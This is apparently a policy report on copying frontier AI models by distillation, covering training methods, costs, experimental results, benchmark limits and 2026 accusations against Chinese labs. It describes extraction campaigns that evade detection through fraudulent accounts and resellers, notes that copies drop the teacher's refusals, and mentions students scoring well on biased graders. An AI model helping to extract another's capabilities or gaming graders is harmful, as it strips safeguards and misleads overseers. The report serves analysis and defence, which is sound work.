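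The same ceiling applies to a method that looks like grading. The Frontier Model Forum describes recipients who train a separate model, called a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. They then reward the student when the discriminator can't tell them apart, so the student scores highest by writing exactly like the teacher.

When a grader or a test judges quality instead, reinforcement learning raises a different quantity:

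expected score = Σₖ p(aₖ | x) R(x, aₖ)

R(x, aₖ) is the score for answer aₖ to request x, and p is again the student's probability. The teacher's probabilities do not appear in the formula, so an answer can score higher than the teacher's. Suppose the teacher writes a slow program for matching patient records and a test that checks the results and measures the time. A student that finds a program twice as fast gets a higher score than the teacher's solution. The teacher only had to state the problem and recognise a correct result, which is often easier than finding the best one.

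Grades are less reliable than tests for this purpose. Lambert describes AI feedback as consistent but biased, and notes that models tend to rate their own answers more highly. A student trained on such grades may learn to produce answers the teacher rates highly rather than better ones. It can surpass the teacher only where the teacher can recognise an answer better than its own. Testing whether a program runs correctly avoids bias towards a particular style, though a badly written test can still reward a wrong solution.

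The student also has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 64 attempts give it a 47% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). If it succeeds once in ten thousand attempts, the chance is 0.6%. Imitating the teacher helps the student get these first successes. In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, fine-tuning on the teacher's answers increased the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more often on the first attempt.

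Tasks with working tests also remain useful after the monopoly developer withdraws access. An archive of answers teaches a student what the teacher could do when it wrote them, but a recipient with many such tasks can keep improving its student as long as it has enough computing power and the tasks remain hard enough to teach something. During a long pause, the student could overtake the teacher in fields where programs can check the work, such as software and mathematics, even if it remained worse at everything else.

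### What the answers would cost

The largest collection of outputs that Anthropic has reported, which it attributes to Alibaba, came to more than 151 million exchanges. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long and the developer charged $25 per million output tokens, each would cost five cents, and the full 302 billion tokens would cost about $7.6 million. Both the length and the price are assumptions, and the price is not a quotation from any current service.

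The assumed length is at least the right order of magnitude. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. Long reasoning traces or software tasks would need more, and at 20,000 tokens per exchange, the same number of exchanges would cost about $76 million. The estimate also leaves out the charge for reading the requests, which can be large when they include long documents or whole programs.

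But few recipients would need 151 million exchanges. Anthropic found that distillation could substantially improve a student model with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. At the assumed price, the million requests that Lambert considers enough for fine-tuning would cost $50,000. If the recipient asked for four answers to each and kept the best, it would pay $200,000.

Buying the same material from people would cost far more. Lambert puts the cost of a human judgement of which answer is better at $1 or more, and that of an AI model's judgement at less than a cent. At $1 each, 151 million human judgements would cost $151 million, twenty times the price of the model's answers. Writing a full answer also takes a person longer than choosing between two.

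The bill is also small next to the cost of developing a frontier model. If that cost were $1 billion, again as an illustration, the 151 million answers would cost about 0.75% of that. The full cost of a copy is higher, because the recipient must also pay engineers and buy computing power for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and someone else has already paid to train the base model. But the teacher's answers may be among the cheapest inputs, even though they are the only one that must come from the monopoly developer.

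Price is therefore a weak defence against copying for a developer that wants to share its model's outputs. The developer would have to charge $100 per answer, 2,000 times the assumed price, to make a million answers cost $100 million. At that rate, the health ministry's ten million ordinary requests would cost $1 billion a year. A subsidy for poorer countries would make both using the model and copying it cheaper. A ministry can also save the exchanges its officials already have with the model in their ordinary work, for almost nothing extra.

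## Estimating how close the copy would come

Cheap answers are of little use to a recipient unless a student trained on them comes close to the monopoly developer's model. The best evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers know the teacher, the student and the training data, and test the student before and after. One way to compare such experiments is by how much of the student's gap to the teacher the training closed:

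share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

A student that rises from 20% to 50% on a test where the teacher scores 80% has closed half the gap.

### From copying style to copying the working

Alpaca, a student model that Stanford researchers released in March 2023, looked like an almost complete success. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for less than $600. In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and its teacher's 89 times.

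Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that comparisons of this kind mislead. They trained student models with up to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Paid raters judged about 70% of a student's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's, but adding more of this data hardly helped on tests of knowledge and programming. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not most of its ability. Starting from a larger base model improved them more than further imitation did.

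Narrow imitation, which trains a model on ChatGPT's outputs for one kind of task, worked better even in that paper. On Natural Questions, a test built from questions people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20% before imitation and 15% after training on general conversations. After training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, it scored 27%, closing 64% of the original gap with ChatGPT, which scored 31%.

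Results improved a lot once students could train on reasoning traces. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six students fine-tuned on 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, a model with 671 billion weights. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8% and a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight base model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, it scored 47.0%.

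Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far less data in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, compared with 60.0% for Gemini. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random from the same pool gave only 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, so careful selection made up for most of the missing data. But the contest has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between these scores mean little.

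A thousand examples can't have taught the s1 student much mathematics. They probably taught it to use mathematics it already knew, by writing out steps and checking them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes an experiment by Lippmann and Yang that supports this explanation. Students trained on artificial traces with a uniform style improved more than students trained on a stronger model's original reasoning. The students of 2023 gained little from copying style, but the style of a reasoning trace includes habits of working that help to solve problems.

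A student model that starts with less knowledge gains less on hard problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports on a Llama model of 3 billion weights trained on traces from three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. On harder competition problems it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% when trained on questions and answers without traces.

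The teacher also has to be well ahead of what the student could reach through reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues used a 14-billion-weight teacher, and in all but one case their students did better with reinforcement learning alone than with distillation alone, the opposite of DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek's teacher was almost 50 times larger, which may explain the difference. A monopoly developer's model would presumably be far ahead of anything its recipients could reach alone, so DeepSeek's case is the closer comparison.

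### Coding and agent work in 2026

Mathematics problems are short and have one correct answer, but the abilities that worry treaty designers, such as AI research and hacking, involve long sequences of actions. Researchers teach these abilities by training student models on trajectories, which are records of an agent's commands and the computer's responses.

In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) collected 207,489 trajectories of two open models repairing real software. One teacher, MiniMax-M2.5, wrote out its reasoning, while the other, Qwen3.5-122B, did not. The student had 30 billion weights and already specialized in programming. The table uses the scores of Qwen3.5-122B, the weaker teacher on these tests, so the shares would be lower against MiniMax-M2.5.

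In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger teacher and much less data. They gave four teachers the same tasks, kept 8,100 successful trajectories from each, and trained identical students. They tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent completes technical jobs by typing commands.

| Experiment | Teacher | Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher's score | Share closed |
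|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5 | SWE-bench Verified (500 Python faults) | 51.6% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 50% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | The same | SWE-bench Multilingual (300 faults) | 33.5% | 57.1% | 68.3% | 68% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | The same | SWE-bench Pro (731 harder tasks) | 28.4% | 36.8% | 53.6% | 33% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | About 3.5% | 15.5% | 69.4% | About 18% |
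| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | About 3.5% | 20.6% | 39.3% | About 48% |

Of the four teacher models, Claude performed best on the tasks but produced the weakest student. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the teachers worked. Claude finished in 3.8 turns on average and rarely looked at a file before changing it. DeepSeek-V3.2 took 7.3 turns and inspected much more, which gave the student a routine it could reuse on other tasks. When the researchers left DeepSeek's inspection steps out of the training, the student's score dropped from 20.6% to 13.8%. Training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts produced a slightly better student than training on 8,100 of Claude's successful ones.

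A monopoly developer can take some comfort from this, because a very capable model that skips visible steps reveals less. But it shouldn't take too much, because a recipient can ask for the steps, and 8,100 trajectories is a very small collection compared with the campaigns companies have reported. With 15,300 trajectories, the student reached 24.3%.

The students in the table are small by current standards, and none had further reinforcement learning after training on the trajectories. Their results probably reflect a modest effort rather than the most a state could do.

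### A formula for the remaining gap

Whether a student's progress levels off short of its teacher is partly a question about scale. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained many pairs of models, with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, and fitted a formula to the results. In words:

student's loss = teacher's loss + a shortfall that shrinks as the student gets larger and trains on more of the teacher's output

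Loss here measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The shortfall shrinks as a power law in the amount of data, so each further reduction takes more data than the one before. For example, if ten times as much data halved the shortfall, cutting it to an eighth would take a thousand times as much. Enlarging the student also reduces the shortfall, but a student that stays small keeps part of it however much data it gets.

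The shortfall also depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would reach by training on ordinary text alone. If the teacher is too far ahead, a small student can learn less from it than from a weaker teacher. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. It favours the monopoly developer only until recipients can run large base models.

The formula can't predict how well a recipient's copy would write software or plan an experiment. The students it is based on trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which a text-only API withholds, and loss on ordinary text is an imperfect guide to ability. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a Qwen3 teacher that specialised in mathematics. One student closed 99% of the difference between its probabilities and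 the teacher's, yet gained only 56% of the teacher's special ability. Training on text the teacher had generated recovered 96% of that ability.

This is likely because the first student learned to match the teacher on the wording of the problems, while the ability lay in the solutions. That is bad for a monopoly developer, because it would be sharing generated text.

### Abilities that spread and safeguards that do not

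Anthropic has studied what a copier could gain by distilling its models. In September 2026 it reported "significant uplift" in agent work, coding, data analysis and reasoning, from fewer exchanges than the detected campaigns had collected. It also found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic's explanation is that a copier captures general reasoning, which helps with almost any task.

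The September report doesn't name the teacher or the students, and gives no number of exchanges, no tests and no scores. "Significant" could mean five percentage points or fifty. Readers therefore can't work out what share of the gap the students closed, or whether any came close to being near-equivalent models.

A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes part of a method for making this estimate. Anthropic fine-tunes base models on transcripts from its own service and tests them on agent tasks in coding, hacking and biology. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the attack uses roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and really improves the student model on such tests. The health ministry in the earlier example generates 40,000 exchanges a day. Assuming 20 exchanges per transcript, the ministry would produce 10,000 transcripts in five working days, but most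 would contain letters and summaries that would teach a student model little about agent tasks.

If Anthropic's finding about biology and hacking holds up, withholding answers on dangerous subjects does less than it seems to stop a student model from improving at them. The testing of Kimi K3 appeared to favour withholding them, since the model was much worse at hacking than the leading models. The two findings are compatible, because better general reasoning may raise a student's hacking from poor to useful but leave it far below the teacher's. Finding a way into a modern browser also takes specialised knowledge and practice. A developer would need to know whether hacking becomes dangerous at the useful level or only at the teacher's.

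Anthropic now states, however, that safeguards do not transfer to copies. This is partly because copiers filter their data for answers that solve the problem, which removes most examples of the teacher refusing a request.

Even a recipient that builds its own safeguards can't rely on the developer's evidence that the original model is safe. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) repeats a distinction from earlier research on copying models between matching the teacher's accuracy on ordinary inputs and fidelity, which means matching its behaviour even on inputs designed to cause mistakes. A recipient that wants the teacher's ability needs only accuracy. A government could learn something about the copy from the monopoly developer's months of safety testing only if the copy's fidelity were high, and nobody trains a copy for fidelity.

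### What holds a student back

The choice of base model can matter as much as the amount of fine-tuning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned differently prepared versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models on the same data, mostly trajectories from the open model GLM-5.2. Tripling the fine-tuning of a 30-billion-weight model, from 33 to 100 billion tokens, raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.1% to 59.7%, and further fine-tuning was by then adding little. Preparing the base model with 100 billion tokens of software projects and some agent trajectories before fine-tuning raised the final score to 63.5%.

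A recipient whose student has stopped improving can therefore often make further gains by returning to an earlier stage of training. This takes a lot of computing power and makes copying a model harder to distinguish from developing one. Singhal and colleagues also tried to predict the final results from quick tests of the base models but found the predictions unreliable, so anyone who wants to know how good a copy could be has to train some copies.

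The student model's size also limits how close the copy can come. DeepSeek's distilled models scored 28.9% on the AIME with 1.5 billion weights and 72.6% with 32 billion, after training on the same examples. A small model can store fewer facts and does less computation per token, and reasoning at greater length can make up for only part of that. A state with access to a large open-weight base model would avoid most of this problem.

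A student model does worse on kinds of tasks that were missing from the requests used to train it. Scale-SWE-Agent, which other researchers trained on about 71,000 trajectories of Python repairs, outscored the best student of Ahmad and colleagues on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, by 64.0% to 61.7%. In other programming languages it scored 45.2%, against 57.1% for the student of Ahmad and colleagues, which had trained on examples in nine languages. Scale-SWE-Agent's Python training still carried over to some extent, as Anthropic's account of general reasoning would suggest.

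Rare abilities are the hardest to collect by accident. Suppose one request in 100,000 brings out an unusual skill in the teacher. The ministry's ten million exchanges would contain about a hundred examples, but an archive of 100,000 exchanges would have a 37% chance of containing none. A recipient can ask for the skill directly only if it knows the teacher has it, and some of a new model's most valuable abilities may be ones its own developer hasn't noticed yet.

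Students can also become unreliable when conditions differ from their training. An agent works through a harness, the software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. Ahmad and colleagues tested their student in two harnesses after training it on trajectories from both. On the multilingual tasks it scored 57.1% in one and 48.4% in the other, where it got stuck repeating itself in 5 to 10% of cases until its turns ran out. A ministry that connected such a student to its own records system would be using it in conditions nobody had tested.

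### Why a benchmark score can overstate equivalence

Two models with similar scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, may perform very differently in practice, for example if the tasks are too easy to separate them. After fine-tuning, Singhal and colleagues' larger Nemotron model solved 74.3% of SWE-bench Verified but only 15.7% of DeepSWE, whose software tasks are longer and harder. A test on which both teacher and copy score above 90% can't reveal a difference that appears only on work lasting several days.

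Training data can also resemble the test too closely. A copier that wants a good score can request thousands of tasks much like the benchmark's. Gudibande and colleagues did this openly with Natural Questions. Their student model nearly matched ChatGPT on that benchmark, but it had gained a skill rather than ChatGPT's general knowledge. Scale-SWE-Agent outscored its rival on SWE-bench Verified but failed most of SWE-bench Pro, so badly that Ahmad and colleagues could not report a meaningful result.

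Graders also make mistakes. The University of Virginia's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* describes a small model that learned from a frontier model to summarise technical papers. Summaries that copied sentences word for word scored higher on several widely used automatic measures than summaries that combined the information better. A student could therefore appear to beat its teacher on those measures by copying more and combining less.

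Small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 5%. The two would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps. Real agents can detect and correct some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, though perhaps less for a student model trained on few examples of recovery.

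Scores can also understate a copy's potential if its owner hasn't yet applied reinforcement learning or the testers use a harness that suits it badly. So a single low score is weak evidence that a copy is harmless.

### Judging a copy

Before opening a model to recipients, a monopoly developer can make its own copies, as Anthropic does, by training the best available open-weight base models on a sample of the answers recipients would see. It should use increasing amounts of data and follow the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. If the copies are still improving at the largest amount tried, the developer has found only a lower limit on how good a copy could be. It can use the same tests on its own copies and on any suspected copy that turns up later.

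The tests should measure the abilities that matter to the treaty. For Forethought's project, these would include automating AI research. For a ban on a dangerous use of AI, they would be the skills that use requires. Each ability should be scored separately, because a copy can lag far behind the teacher in law and history, which lowers its average, and still match it at designing training runs. The signatories should also agree before testing on what score would count as near-equivalent, because a developer that sets the threshold after seeing the scores will be under pressure to set it high enough that the copy falls short.

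Testers should write the tasks after the copy's training data was complete, keep them private, and make some hard enough that the teacher fails. They also need many tasks to measure the score precisely. If a model solves a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 50%, that is 9 percentage points with 30 tasks, as on the AIME, and 2.5 points with 400. To give the copy a fair chance, testers should try more than one harness and allow it enough time to work.

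Each task needs several attempts, because an average score doesn't show how consistent a model is. After the fullest preparation, the smaller Nemotron model solved 64.5% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt and 75.0% with three. If every attempt had an independent 64.5% chance of success, the model would solve 96% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. The actual figure means that the model solves many tasks dependably but hardly ever solves about a quarter of the full set. Testers can report both the share of tasks a model solves at least once and the share it solves every time. The share solved every time matters more where nobody can check the work. The share solved at least once matters more where a program can pick out the successful attempt, as in much of software development and hacking.

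The last step is to convert the copy's score into a lag, which requires running the same tasks on the developer's earlier models. Suppose the developer finished models in January, June and November that score 40%, 55% and 70% on AI research tasks, and that a copy scoring 60% appears in December. The developer's models gained three points a month, so they passed 60% in late July, and the copy lags by a little over four months. A standard error of 2.5 points in the copy's score shifts this estimate by a little under a month in either direction.

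The lag can differ when measured by consistency. If the same three models solve 30%, 45% and 62% of the tasks on every attempt, and the copy solves 42%, the developer reached the copy's level in May and the lag is seven months. A designer who needs a three-month pause could accept either lag, provided the developer is still improving its models. If the developer stopped in November, the copy's remaining shortfall of 10 or 20 points matters more than either lag.

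## What labs have done with competitors' outputs

Companies that distil a competitor's model rarely disclose their training data, so most accounts come from the companies whose models they allegedly copied. Those companies can count the requests they received but can't see how the answers were used.

### Accusations from January 2025 to June 2026

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and the low reported cost of its models shook the technology industry. OpenAI soon suspected that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, later told Congress in written testimony that DeepSeek had created R1 through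 a distillation attack, and noted that a DeepSeek paper describes using external data to improve the model. But external data can include web pages and public collections of problems as well as a competitor's answers, so the description doesn't establish the source of R1's ability.

OpenAI took its complaint to Congress on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. It alleged that DeepSeek had continued to copy ChatGPT over the previous year while preparing a major new model, according to the Washington think tank FDD (*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property*, 2026). Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, published extracts containing OpenAI's most specific claim, that DeepSeek employees had developed software to collect American models' outputs automatically and had reached those models through intermediaries that hid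 where the requests came from.

Eleven days later, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and information attached to the requests. It says it traced this information to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

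Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. During the campaign, MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The company evidently had a collection system that could change teacher models quickly, and thought the newer model was worth switching to.

On 23 April, the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo about Chinese distillation. He wrote that the copiers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models but could make similar ones to sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the copies "appear to match" American models at a fraction of the cost. Both statements can be true if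 the copies do well on benchmarks but worse on harder or less familiar work, as some student models did in controlled experiments. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, a much larger company. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. In it, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the total exceeds what Anthropic had attributed in February to the other three companies combined. Anthropic warned that distillation would help China reach the level of Claude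 Mythos Preview, an advanced model that Anthropic had not opened to the general public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

### Anthropic's September figures

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The totals are misleading on their own because they cover periods of very different lengths. The daily averages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's figures, counting May to July as 92 days.

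| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day | What the company used Claude for, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces to train its Qwen models; help with its own AI research |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Reasoning traces; answering its own customers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Reasoning traces; answering some of its own customers |
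| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Collecting and cleaning reasoning traces; grading answers; writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Reworking its customers' coding sessions into training data; judging answers |

Moonshot's total was almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many exchanges per day. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have needed about four hours to send the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. But a short period may cover only a company's busiest days, so these averages aren't a reliable basis for estimating a full year's total.

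The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place in May or later, that leaves at least 122 million of the 151 million for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. Either Alibaba sped up after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

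There are no totals for the remaining two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. They got at least some of their material through resellers of access to Claude and of records of other people's exchanges, so a count of their own requests would be a poor measure of how much they obtained.

### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies list the models each company used. They say StepFun, for instance, used nine versions of Claude and GPT between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve its Step 4 model at coding and agent work. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment. It also notes the agencies' cautious wording that the companies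 acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not accuse the government of directing them.

The agencies are less cautious about how much distillation matters. They call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the size of a campaign shows how much effort went into it, but not how much the company's progress depended on the answers it collected. A company could collect answers on a huge scale and still owe most of its progress to its own research.

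Some of the details about DeepSeek don't fit the calendar. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve models to train R1 and V3, the general model on which it built R1. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve teachers came out later:

| Teacher on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
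| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

None of these eight could have helped to train the original V3 or R1, and the last three also came out after the period the agencies specify. The agencies may be thinking of later versions, because DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names during 2025. In that case, most of the list is irrelevant to the original R1, whose release started the suspicions. The list does not include OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek would have had most reason to copy in late 2024.

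The dates also weaken the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which they call misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which appeared before those eight teachers existed. Buying answers might not have raised it much anyway. At the five cents per answer assumed earlier, ten million answers would add $500,000, or about 9%. The criticism is stronger if the missing cost is what American companies spent developing the teachers, since DeepSeek would have benefited from that spending without paying for it.

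The entry for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, even though OpenAI published that model's weights for others to use and adapt. The agencies' claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report from the same month. That report mentions only one distillation case involving models of the Fable or Mythos class, and it describes Zhipu as the company targeting Fable. Moonshot may have reached Fable through a cloud provider or reseller without Anthropic recognising it. Otherwise, one of the two accounts is incomplete or wrong.

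These problems are a reason to treat the agencies' lists as intelligence summaries, possibly compiled in haste, and to look for confirmation before relying on any entry, but they do not show that the companies are innocent.

### What Chinese researchers have published

Some of the best evidence comes from people who trained on American models' outputs and wrote about it. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Reuters concluded that distillation in China had grown from academic experiments into ordinary industrial practice, with software to automate the work and specialist staff to prepare the data.

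In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. So Chinese researchers were training on o1's answers two months before DeepSeek released R1, although this is not evidence that DeepSeek did the same. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

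Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it.

An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covered more than 80 papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. In one case, members of a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit wanted to use AI on sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese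 model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a model that monitors social media.

Counting the documents that mention distillation would exaggerate the amount of copying from American companies. Some of the military papers in the two reviews describe shrinking an image-recognition model to fit on a drone, and Reuters does not identify an American model as the teacher in those papers. Government documents encourage companies to use distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, but do not tell them to distil American models.

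### How far the accusations can be trusted

Almost every accuser has something to gain. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that when Anthropic wrote to the Senate, it was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, and its head of policy was urging Congress to tighten controls on advanced chips in response. Anthropic has long supported such controls, and argues that they look useless only because people overlook how much of China's rapid progress depends on American models. OpenAI competes with Chinese models that are available without a subscription, and the US government is itself competing with China.

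But Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings whom Osmonbekov interviewed, thought that investors would mainly take the accusation as a reason to doubt Anthropic's future profits. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have made it only to impress investors, since doing so advertised that competitors can copy its product.

The accused also have interests at stake. Moonshot denies having built Kimi K3 by distillation and credits its own innovations. China's foreign ministry called the American claims unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry says many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

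Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's totals because the company publishes counts, dates and descriptions of the campaigns but not the underlying logs. Other companies' complaints give its claims some support. Mahmood lists Google and xAI among the accusers, and Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. The joint advisory may not be fully independent confirmation, since the agencies could have relied partly on information from the same companies.

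Chinese researchers certainly train models on the outputs of American models, because they have published papers about it. Several large companies very likely also do so covertly and on a much larger scale, but the figures are mostly Anthropic's own claims. It is still unknown how much this training improved their models.

### Why exchange counts do not measure benefit

An exchange in Anthropic's totals isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges made over ten days in June, most of which went to cleaning reasoning traces that Zhipu had already collected. During another ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, saving at least some of them. An agent fixing a single software bug can also use dozens of exchanges.

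If, for example, only one in twenty of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges became a finished training example, Alibaba would still have about 7.5 million examples, over seven times Lambert's figure of a million for fine-tuning. It might have gained nearly as much from far fewer. The project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used 10,750 examples, about one for every 14,000 exchanges in Alibaba's total.

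DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges, but they included requests for step-by-step reasoning and for grades on other answers, both of which are unusually useful for training. They could have helped DeepSeek more than several million routine coding requests helped MiniMax, so the totals don't show which companies benefited most.

The totals can also be too low, because they leave out anything Anthropic failed to detect, exchanges that a company bought from someone else, and everything collected from GPT, Gemini or Grok.

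The companies' behaviour is better evidence that they expected a benefit. Alibaba replaced thousands of banned accounts, and MiniMax reorganised its collection within a day to reach a newer teacher model. Companies don't usually go to this trouble for data they consider worthless. But they may also have wanted to use Claude itself, as a programming assistant for their engineers or as a better product to offer their customers.

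### The dispute over the narrowed gap

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic made a slightly weaker claim than the official in February, writing that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

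Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. A lab that learns from each new American model soon after its release would stay a fairly constant distance behind, but so would one that reads the published research, hires good engineers and repeats what works. The size of the gap therefore does not settle whether Chinese labs depend on distillation.

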